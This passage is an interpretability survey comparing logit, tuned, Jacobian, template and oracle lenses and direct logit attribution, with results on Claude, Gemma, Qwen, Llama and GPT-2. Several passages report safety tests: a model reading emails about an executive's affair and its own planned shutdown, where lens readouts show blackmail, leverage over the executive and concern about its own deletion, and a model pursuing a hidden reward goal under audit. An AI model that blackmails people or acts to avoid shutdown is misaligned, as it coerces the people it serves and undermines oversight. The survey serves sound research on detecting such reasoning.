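Otherwise (0, 0) stays (0, 0).

A regression that fits a linear map from activations to final vectors has only these two cases to fit, and the rule "red = 2 × Mars" matches both exactly. The fitted map therefore turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), which gives "red" a probability of 73%. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, but it also fits perfectly here by giving "red" 73%, so it has in effect learned to reproduce the later layers' computation.

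The derivative leads to a different readout. If the "Mars" entry rises from 1 to 1.01, it stays above the threshold and the later layers still add exactly 2. If it rises from 0 to 0.01, they still add nothing. So a small change in the "Mars" entry has no effect on "red" and changes "Mars" in the output by the same amount. J_ℓ is the identity, so the J-lens leaves (1, 0) unchanged and gives "Mars" a probability of 73%.

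The J-lens wrongly predicts what the model will say, while the tuned lens outputs a word that is not yet in the activation. The logit lens also outputs "Mars" here, but only because the example has no change of coordinates. If the later layers also rotated the activation, J_ℓ would include the rotation, but the logit lens would fail because it doesn't correct for it.

The disagreement depends on the threshold. If the later layers added twice the "Mars" entry to the "red" entry, the derivative would be 2 everywhere. J_ℓ would then turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), and both lenses would output "red". The J-lens shows intermediate concepts when the step from concept to answer behaves like a switch and the activations are far enough from the point where it flips, not because it has a special ability to recognize them.

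The distribution of the activations matters too. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a theorem from statistics which says that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), then

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where f is the computation of the later layers and Cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the slope that a least-squares regression would find. So with Gaussian activations, averaging derivatives and fitting a regression give the same matrix, even when f is not linear.

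The Mars example also shows this if the "Mars" entry follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as before (both 0.5) and the threshold is a steep but smooth step. Some activations now lie on the steep part, where the derivative is huge. The average derivative is 2 times the height of the bell curve at the threshold, or 2 × 0.80 ≈ 1.6, and the regression slope is also 1.6. The J-lens now scores "Mars" at 1 and "red" at 1.6, so it reads "red". It could read "Mars" before only because the activations formed two separate clusters at 0 and 1.

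Yan and colleagues treat any departure from the regression slope as a bias of the J-lens, but in the original Mars example the same departure keeps "Mars" readable. It hurts when the user wants to predict later activations, but can help when the user wants to find out what the current activation holds.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference similarly in an invited review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He says a regression picks up whatever later computation tends to produce when a concept is present, whereas the effect of a tiny change mostly reflects the concept itself, because the change leaves the model's switches where they are.

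### Comparing the lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (layer numbers again run from 0 to 100). The results for their prompt about the colour of a planet were much like those in the toy example. From lower to higher layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" also appeared in its readout at some layers, but further down the list. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens gave the next letter, while the J-lens gave a coherent series of intermediate concepts.

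For a systematic test, they assembled six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry and typos. They chose one position in each prompt and counted the concept as found if it was among the lens's top k tokens at that position in any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score.

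The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens trailed both and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, and training a lens to predict the next token does little to make it show anything else.

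They then tested whether the directions affected the model's output. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. This is partly expected, because the J-lens picks directions by their effect on the output. In a second test, the researchers swapped one concept for another in the activation and checked whether the model gave the answer that belonged to the new concept. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In Claude models of three sizes, such swaps succeeded substantially more often with J-lens directions than with the others, which is harder to explain by how the J-lens picks its directions.

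The order was reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, since they didn't design the J-lens to predict the next token. Because which lens does better depends on the test, the tuned lens is the better choice for finding when the model's prediction settles, and the J-lens for finding unspoken steps.

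The comparison also casts doubt on the tuned lens's success in the first third of the network. Its directions for tokens there were almost the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, although its predictions were much better. When the researchers removed the constant b_ℓ, the two lenses' readouts became almost identical, so nearly all of the improvement came from a vector that is the same for every input. Such a constant can improve average predictions by raising the probability of common tokens, without using any information from the activation. This may help explain why Gupta and colleagues found so many common tokens in the first-layer readouts of Pythia 6.9B, although that is a different model and its lens would need the same check.

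The three lenses gradually come to agree in later layers. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens shows intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From layer 62 to 92, the J-lens and logit lens readouts become more alike, while the tuned lens keeps showing the expected output. In the last few layers, all three show the next token.

### Results on other models

Smaller models also show a gap between the J-lens and the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, gives an example from Google's 34-layer open model Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, then "legs" and "claws" at layer 25, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

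*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B by counting the prompts on which each lens found that the model suppressed an answer. The Jacobian lens led most clearly in the late intermediate layers. It was more useful for reading activations than for changing them, but the interventions covered only 25 prompts, 18 of which used the same kind of framing.

The gap between the J-lens and the logit lens seems to depend on how far a model's layers move from the output's coordinates. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. One prompt led the models to describe a ball game without naming it. In the middle of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the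 right word weakly throughout, and the J-lens mainly made it stand out more.

The evidence on interventions is more mixed than the Claude results suggest. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens and the tuned lens are of little use for interventions. However, *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that the logit lens is better for one kind of edit and the J-lens for another on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B.

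The experiments covered four tasks, such as naming a country's capital. One kind of edit pushed the last token's activation towards a different answer, such as "Tokyo" instead of "Paris". With the logit lens direction, the new answer ranked first for at least 90% of items from layer 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task. The J-lens direction reached that level only between layers 22 and 30. The other kind of edit replaced "France" with "Japan" in the activation at the country's token and left the model to compute the capital. The J-lens direction succeeded on 73% of pairs at its best layer, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction at the same layer.

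Zahedi and colleagues explain that a logit lens direction added at the last token passes almost unchanged to the output layer, which turns it into the word. A J-lens direction is one that later layers usually turn into the word, so it works better as an input to further computation. At layer 8, the two directions for the same word have an average cosine similarity of only 0.06.

### Replications and objections

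Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and Nanda and two collaborators tried to reproduce its main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the J-lens from just 25 prompts and wrote their own versions of the six test sets. They also tested simpler explanations, for example by swapping the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

The multilingual and typo results replicated, both for reading and for intervention. Scores on associations were low, but Nanda counts this as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words often ranked high. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

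Multi-step facts were harder to judge. Swapping the intermediate concept did change the answer, but swapping the answer itself worked better throughout. Another possible explanation is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" share a general "French" component, which the model may add to a separate "capital city" component without first working out the country. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer only because it also changes part of "Paris". In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, which makes this explanation unlikely for those layers. Nanda suspects that the test couldn't distinguish the two explanations in Qwen because the facts Qwen could answer were too easy.

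Nanda also questions where the J-lens's advantage comes from. Gurnee and colleagues had tested versions that count only the effect on the current position. On their measures, these versions were only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from including effects on later positions, although they present the method mainly as a way to correct for differences in coordinates between layers.

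Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves several facts, including basketball, before the text has established which of them it will need. "Basketball" is a poor guess for the next word but a good one for some later word, so a lens that accounts only for the next word is less likely to show it.

But the tests may understate the value of the coordinate correction. A concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, and many concepts persist into the late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that the single-position version is still better than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers, but this is an impression from looking at readouts.

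The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In an independent test of the 124-million-parameter version, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested. On the 355-million-parameter version, the J-lens ranked it higher at only one of 23 layers, and by a negligible margin. Computing the J-lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but they were still worse than the logit lens's.

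This contradicts the Claude results less directly than it seems to, because the J-lens was also the worst predictor of the next token in Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the words up to five positions ahead, which is more surprising because its average includes effects on later positions. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, so we don't know whether the J-lens would find them in GPT-2.

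Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. However, trying it takes relatively little compute. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, computing a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well.

### Whether the model or the lens makes early readouts noisy

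In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or that they may contain them in a form the lens can't read, because one average matrix approximates so many layers poorly.

There is good evidence that the lens is at least partly to blame. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues measured the error from replacing the later layers with a linear map and the error from activations not being Gaussian. Both were larger in earlier layers.

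Zahedi and colleagues tested this more directly by looking for words that must be present. At the token for a country's name, the J-lens ranked that name first or second from layer 1 of Gemma onward. For words in their antonym and translation tasks, it ranked the word only about 200th at its own token in layer 4. Yet when they copied the whole activation of a different word into that position, the model gave the new word's antonym or translation in 80% to 88% of cases. The activation therefore contained the word in a form the model could use.

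They found that words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. "Flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, while "decorative" has one. A country's name affects the output in much the same way wherever it occurs, but the effect of "flat" depends on its sense, which the model determines from context only around layer 16. Averaging over many contexts therefore removes much of the effect that the early activation would have in any one of them.

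Changing how the lens averages may therefore recover some of the missing content. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results with learned weights. Yan and colleagues keep only the 10% to 20% of positions where small changes have the largest effects, which they report makes the lens much better at finding intermediate concepts. When a different average reveals a concept in the same activation, the original lens must have missed it.

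Words from the input are an easy case because the model has them from the start. It has to compute an intermediate concept like "Mars", so the concept is absent from the earliest layers, but it can still form long before it reaches the top of a readout. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked "Texas" high at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 of 34. The top word there remained "Dallas" until layer 28, so looking only at top words would have placed the concept 22 layers too late.

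## What the vocabulary can and cannot name

Even a lens that corrects for the skipped layers can identify a concept only through tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a token's rank depends partly on properties of the token itself.

### Fragments, senses and lost relations

In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Gurnee and colleagues found "black" and "ext" among the top J-lens tokens at one position. "Black" is the first piece of "blackmail", and "ext" probably begins "extortion". For a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest token was "phot". Someone who knows the text can complete these fragments, but "black" alone could also mean the colour.

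The problem grows with the number of tokens in a word. On questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens was good at finding single-token concepts but found longer ones much less often. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help, probably because a later token, such as "mail" in "blackmail", only becomes likely once the model has written "black".

This limit may also apply to numbers. Many models split numbers into single digits, so 22 has no token of its own, although Nanda thinks such models probably have a direction for it. In Claude, when one country's J-lens direction was replaced with another's, the model correctly answered questions about the new country, such as its capital or language, in 42 of 48 trials. The same swap with number words never worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions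 for them may differ from those of the number tokens.

Vocabularies also differ between models. *The Latin Substrate* uses Llama-2 for its illustrations because it has single tokens for characters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Llama-3 breaks these characters into bytes, which makes the readout hard to follow.

A token can also be too coarse to separate a word's senses. "Bug" has one row in W_U, and so one score, whether the text is about insects or software. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits each row of W_U into a small number of learned features that many tokens share, then measures how much each feature contributes to a token's score. In Qwen3.5-2B, insect features contributed more to "bug" in one context and software features in the other. Across 20 ambiguous words, eight features per sense were enough to identify the intended sense with 90% accuracy,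 compared with 41% with shuffled training labels. So the vector that reaches the unembedding does distinguish the senses, but the ranking of tokens doesn't show the distinction.

Relations between concepts are harder to recover. If a readout contains "dog", "man" and "bite", we can't tell from it who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues call this the "bag of concepts" problem, and one of their tests shows its practical effect. A model had seen a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for a random odd number, it answered 42. An auditing agent had to judge claims about what the model had registered, such as whether the model's answer had achieved a hidden goal. The agent scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens, which gave it "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and 10 with a tool that writes explanations in sentences. However, the correct answers came from an earlier study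 that used the same sentence-writing tool, so the comparison favours it.

### Frequent tokens and long vectors

Some tokens rank high on almost any text. In GPT-2, the final normalization adds a learned constant, which the unembedding turns into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. In the independent GPT-2 test that compared the J-lens with the logit lens, these values had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the model's own next token a median rank of 43, compared with 910 without the bonuses and penalties. Much of the lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from favouring common tokens.

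The same test shows how easily this can mislead a researcher. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The length of a token's row in W_U matters as well. If u_w is the row for token w and x is the vector that reaches the unembedding, then

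score of w = u_w · x = ‖u_w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, measured the rows in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Their mean length was 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and normalized activations had a length of about 90.

Suppose one token's row is a standard deviation longer than average (1.75) and another's is a standard deviation shorter (1.29). The activation points slightly more towards the shorter row, with a cosine of 0.12 compared with 0.10. The scores are then

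long row: 90 × 1.75 × 0.10 ≈ 15.8

short row: 90 × 1.29 × 0.12 ≈ 13.9

The token with the longer row gets about six times the probability, although the activation matches the other token's direction better. A longer row also lowers the score when the activation points away from it, so tokens with long rows are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. People normally look only at the top. One safeguard is to compare a token's score with its average score on unrelated texts.

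### The template lens and the oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways of going beyond single tokens. Their template lens assigns a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, whatever their length in tokens. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position to get μ_w. The direction for the word is

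t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. To read an activation, researchers take its dot product with each t_w.

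The formula is related to the J-lens. Let p_w(h) be the probability that the model says w next. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the theorem that Yan and colleagues applied to the J-lens gives

average gradient of p_w = Σ⁻¹ × average of p_w(h)(h − μ)

The average on the right weights each activation by how likely the model is to say w, so it points in the same direction as μ_w − μ. The template therefore approximates the direction that would make the whole word more likely, as a J-lens direction does for a token.

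The template lens gave "blackmail" where the J-lens gave "black", and ranked "photosynthesis" first where the J-lens gave "phot". In another test, the model had to name the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the template lens's direction for "Tchaikovsky" with its direction for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for the first pieces of the names, "tch" and "beeth", did not produce this change. Across 126 questions, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of every length, and it roughly matched the J-lens on single-token concepts.

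It also sometimes shows the answer too early instead of the intermediate concept, as does the tuned lens, which also fits a linear predictor of the model's output. Some words ranked high on many unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them from the list. At the last layer, the word the model went on to produce was among the top ten only 67% of the time. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the whole list takes millions. Even then, a concept that is not on the list can't appear.

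The oracle lens does not need a list. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template direction, then froze it. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose a set of phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward depended on how well a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' directions reconstructed the activation.

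Ten phrases of four tokens each can be much more specific than single tokens. When a user of Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic". In the blackmail test, they included "personal leverage over him". At most positions the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they were often comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email about the planned shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued from the same place, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

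On average, the oracle lens accounted for 31% of the variance of whitened activations, which are activations rescaled so that every direction varies equally. The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires training two extra models. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it produces fewer fabrications than other tools that write free text, because the frozen reconstructor can't adapt to made-up phrases. This is plausible, but a good reconstruction is evidence for the set of directions, not for every detail of the wording.

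### Concepts that another vocabulary can name

A different vocabulary can make different concepts visible. A Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, and Qwen's vocabulary includes some short Chinese phrases as single tokens. When Nanda's group applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, they noticed four such tokens: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence").

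The tokens first appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words look like ordinary prose, but the line break suggests a song or a poem, and "song" or "poem" soon appeared in the readout. The group found the same tokens on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short, unclear sentences. The tokens were less common when extra text made the meaning clear, and much less common in Wikipedia articles. Steering the model away from these directions made it worse at working out the context of ambiguous sentences.

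Nanda's group thinks the tokens may mark a step in which the model identifies the kind of text it is reading. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies take the same step but have no single token that names it. The results are preliminary, and the published examples of steering were hand-picked. Some of the readouts also have a simpler possible explanation. In Chinese, someone who asks what a sentence means usually puts these words after the sentence. The J-lens counts effects on later tokens, so it could rank these words high after a puzzling sentence just because such a question often follows. The steering results are some evidence against this explanation, but steering can also damage a model in other ways.

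### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler and colleagues started this debate with Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave the model French, German or Russian words to translate into Chinese, Chinese words to repeat, and Chinese sentences with a missing word to fill in. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation from the logit lens. They avoided the tuned lens because it would hide any detour through English.

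When the model translated "fleur" into Chinese, "flower" was the top-ranked word in the middle layers, and the correct 花 ranked first only near the end. In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, the readout was almost uniform up to layer 40. English translations had the higher probability from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese words from layer 71 on.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts that are not words of any language but lie closer to English words than to others. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then works in English. They measured how closely activations align with the rows of W_U, on a scale where a typical token's own row scores 100%. The activations scored only about 20% up to layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of what they contained in the middle layers was irrelevant to the immediate choice of a token.

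Later work found that the effect depends on the word and the model. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B it rarely did for function words such as articles and prepositions. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya, which had the most multilingual training, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Some matches in related languages are ambiguous because a word like "water" is the same in Dutch and English.

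The language in the readout is also not always English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) examined readouts at the first token of models' written reasoning. The readouts from Qwen-3 and Swallow, a model adapted to Japanese, contained many Chinese tokens, while those from CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, were mostly Japanese from the early layers. The study treats these readouts as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

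Latin letters in a readout don't necessarily spell English words. *The Latin Substrate* tested models on rewriting Malayalam words in Devanagari and four other scripts. For the word for "tiger", pieces of its romanized form *kaduva*, such as "ka" and "va", appeared in Llama-2-13B's logit lens before the Devanagari characters did. These pieces spell the sounds of the Malayalam word rather than translate it, so at least in this task the preference is for Latin script, not English. The same kind of readout appeared with all five target scripts.

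The main objection is that English tokens may score high because of geometry. In the review for Anthropic, Nanda points out that the rows for an English word and its translation are probably similar and differ mainly by a language component. If English rows are also somewhat longer, perhaps because English tokens are more frequent, English tokens will rank at the top more often.

A small example shows how far this can go. Let c be the direction for the meaning "flower", e a direction for English and z one for Chinese. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The row for "flower" is 1.2c + e and the row for 花 is c + z. Suppose that a middle-layer activation is 10c, so it contains the meaning and no language at all. Without normalization, the scores are 12 for "flower" and 10 for 花, and the lens gives "flower" a probability of

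e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

where the e in this formula is the number 2.718. If later layers add 5z, the score of 花 rises to 15 and its probability to 95%. The readout passes from English to Chinese, just as in Llama-2, although the activation never contained anything English. The English row in this example is only about 10% longer than the Chinese one, less than one standard deviation of the lengths in Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues give no separate lengths for English and Chinese, so they do not rule this out. In fact, their own explanation is similar, because in their sketch English tokens also have a stronger concept component.

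He and colleagues provide direct evidence that the language of a readout can come from the lens. They computed Jacobian lenses for the same model from English text and from Chinese text, and applied both to the same activations. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt at one layer, while two lenses computed from different samples of the same language gave different top tokens on at most 10% of prompts there. Yet the same feature often contributed most to both the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens, in up to 78% of prompts at one layer. This suggests that the two tokens were often different words for something like the same concept. The logit lens isn't fitted to text, but an unembedding trained mostly on English could have a similar effect.

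Interventions on lens directions only partly answer the objection. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English as well as the Chinese answer 大. When the researchers swapped the English directions for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The model therefore used something along those directions, but it could have been the meaning that the English and Chinese words share. In the toy example, removing the activation's component along the "flower" row would remove 59% of the meaning component c, even though the activation contains no English.

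The objection is much weaker against the claim that the model determines meaning before language. The rows of W_U are the same at every layer, so their lengths alone can't explain why the readout changes from English to Chinese around layer 70. The activation itself must change there, most likely because the model adds the target language to a meaning it has already computed.

Steering experiments, which do not depend on ranking tokens, give some support to a real bias towards English. Schut and colleagues steered models towards topics such as animals, using directions computed from sentences in different languages. English directions worked best, even when the output was in another language. If the models represented topics without regard to language, directions from all languages should have worked about equally well. But English directions could also have worked best because models represent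 English sentences more accurately, making those directions less noisy.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compared the logit lens with patching. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words in the lens rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens became prominent only from layer 24. Patching gave mostly the same order, with effects starting around layer 16 for English and Latin script and around layer 24 for other scripts. This agreement makes the order more credible, though the percentages may still reflect how common English function words are.

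Interventions also support the findings on script. *The Latin Substrate* computed a steering direction from Hindi and Arabic text and their romanized versions, and this direction also switched the output of many other languages to Latin letters. The opposite direction worked less consistently and occasionally pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching five attention heads throughout the output switched Hindi from Latin letters to Devanagari every time. These experiments show that the model can change script while largely keeping the meaning, but they do not show that it needs the romanized syllables as an intermediate step.

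Nanda still thinks that models represent things in English by default, although Chinese models may use a mixture. A more decisive experiment would change only the part of an English word's direction that its translation does not share. If the model computes in English, this change should disrupt its answers in Chinese, whereas removing e in the small example would change nothing.

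## Reading weights, neurons and learned features through the output layer

Researchers also apply the unembedding to what a single feed-forward layer, attention head or neuron adds to the residual stream. The result should list the tokens that this component makes more likely. Like the logit lens, this method ignores everything that later layers do. The omission matters even more here because later components often respond to what earlier ones added.

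### Dividing a token's score among components

Write the sum that makes up the final activation as c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n, with one vector for each component (the token embedding counts as one). In many models, the final normalization divides this sum by its root-mean-square size S and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If G is the diagonal matrix of these factors and u_w is the row of W_U for token w, then

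score of w = u_w · G(c_1 + … + c_n) / S = (u_w · G c_1) / S + … + (u_w · G c_n) / S

S depends on all the components, so researchers run the model, record S, and treat it as a constant for that input. Each term then depends on only one component and is called that component's direct effect on w. This procedure is called direct logit attribution, and its terms add up exactly to the model's score. The score can be split down to individual attention heads and neurons, because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs and a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons.

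Holding S fixed hides one way in which components affect each other. When a researcher removes a component, the final vector usually gets shorter, S falls to a smaller value S′, and the normalization magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the full change, with scores measured from the vocabulary's average:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

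Suppose a token has a score of 12, one head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head gives S/S′ = 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. This drop is almost half smaller than the expected 0.5, even though the outputs of the other components are unchanged.

Pythia-160M provides a clean test because its attention and feed-forward layers at the same depth run in parallel, so only the output step follows a head in the last layer. When Rushing and Nanda replaced one such head's output with its output on unrelated text, S fell on 91% of the tokens that the head had helped most. When they used zeros instead, S fell on all of them. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been adding to it. Across their experiments, this rescaling accounted for possibly 30% of the apparent compensation for removed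 heads.

### Large effects that cancel

A more serious error can occur even when S hardly changes. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to a token's score, a later head subtracts 2.5, and everything else contributes 4, for a total of 4.5. Direct logit attribution assigns the two heads effects of +3 and −2.5, so both look important.

The earlier head's contribution depends on why the later head subtracts 2.5. The later head may be reading the earlier head's output and writing most of it back with the opposite sign. In that case, removing the earlier head would leave nothing to cancel, and the score would fall by only 0.5, to 4. If the later head is responding to something else in the text, it would still subtract 2.5, and the score would fall by 3, to 1.5. The attribution is the same in both cases. Attribution can also miss a component's contribution entirely. For example, a head that writes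 "Mars", which a later layer turns into "red", may have no direct effect on "red".

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case of cancellation in a small model with four layers. They suspected that models manage the residual stream like memory, with later components clearing out information that is no longer needed. To track the output b of one head in the first layer, they computed its share of the residual stream a at each later point:

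projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio was about 1 just after the early head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. Janiak and colleagues then kept that output out of the values that these six heads read. This raised the ratio after the third layer from 0.12 to 0.91, so the six heads were mostly responding to the early head's output rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

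The early head could still appear important in an attribution. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution shows the head favouring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced this head's activations with ones from 300 unrelated texts. Its attributed effect stayed about the same, so it can't have come from the content of the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the effects of other heads with high attributions. In a sample of ordinary text, the direct effects of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect.

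The example came from a search for tokens that line up with this head's output, so it shows that such an error can happen, not how often it does. The head's output may also be useful to components that read it before it is erased, and the head's direct effect doesn't measure that. One suggested safeguard is to average over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out.

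Cancellation on a larger scale seems to be normal. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured the direct effects of individual neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's value vector) in 18 models. For every point of net score these components gave the predicted token, they added a median of about eight points and subtracted seven.

This makes any count of "important" components depend heavily on the definition. Oskin ranked a model's 46,080 components by effect and found that the top 53 added up to 90% of the net score. When the effects were added without their signs, reaching 90% of the total took 23,971 components. The smaller count alone doesn't show that the other components are irrelevant, because their effects are large but cancel out. Removal tests give the smaller count some support, since removing a median of 13 top-ranked components changed the prediction,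 while removing the same number of random ones rarely did.

### Compensation by later layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct effect on the output with the effect of removing that layer, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, the direct effect was larger than the effect of removal for most prompts and layers. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. If attribution were a good guide to importance, the effect of removing a component should be at least as large as its direct effect, and larger if later layers also relied on it.

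To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct effect after removing one attention layer. In one example they removed layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Many later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. The loss from removing a component can therefore shrink both because another component adds more to the score and because components that had been counteracting the removed one subtract less. The model's training did not use dropout, the common practice of switching parts off at random, so it had not been trained to cope with missing parts.

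Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Therefore, no fixed correction factor can convert a component's direct effect into the effect of removing it. In Oskin's main model, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct effects lowered the predicted token's score by only 42% to 50% of the amount calculated by attribution.

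Attribution is also biased toward late layers, which write more directly in the output's coordinates. In the same model, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct effect of the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%.

Removing a component can also mislead, because a backup component can take over and hide what the removed one normally does. Direct effects measure what each component wrote on the normal run, while removal measures what the model can't replace, so a claim that a component matters is strongest when both agree.

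### Correct answers that late layers override

Some researchers use readings of late components to explain why a model gives a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". Most of the models were little better than chance at choosing between 1, 2 and 3. Yet linear probes on the last token of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words outside the probes' training data. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, but the probes could often still decode the count.

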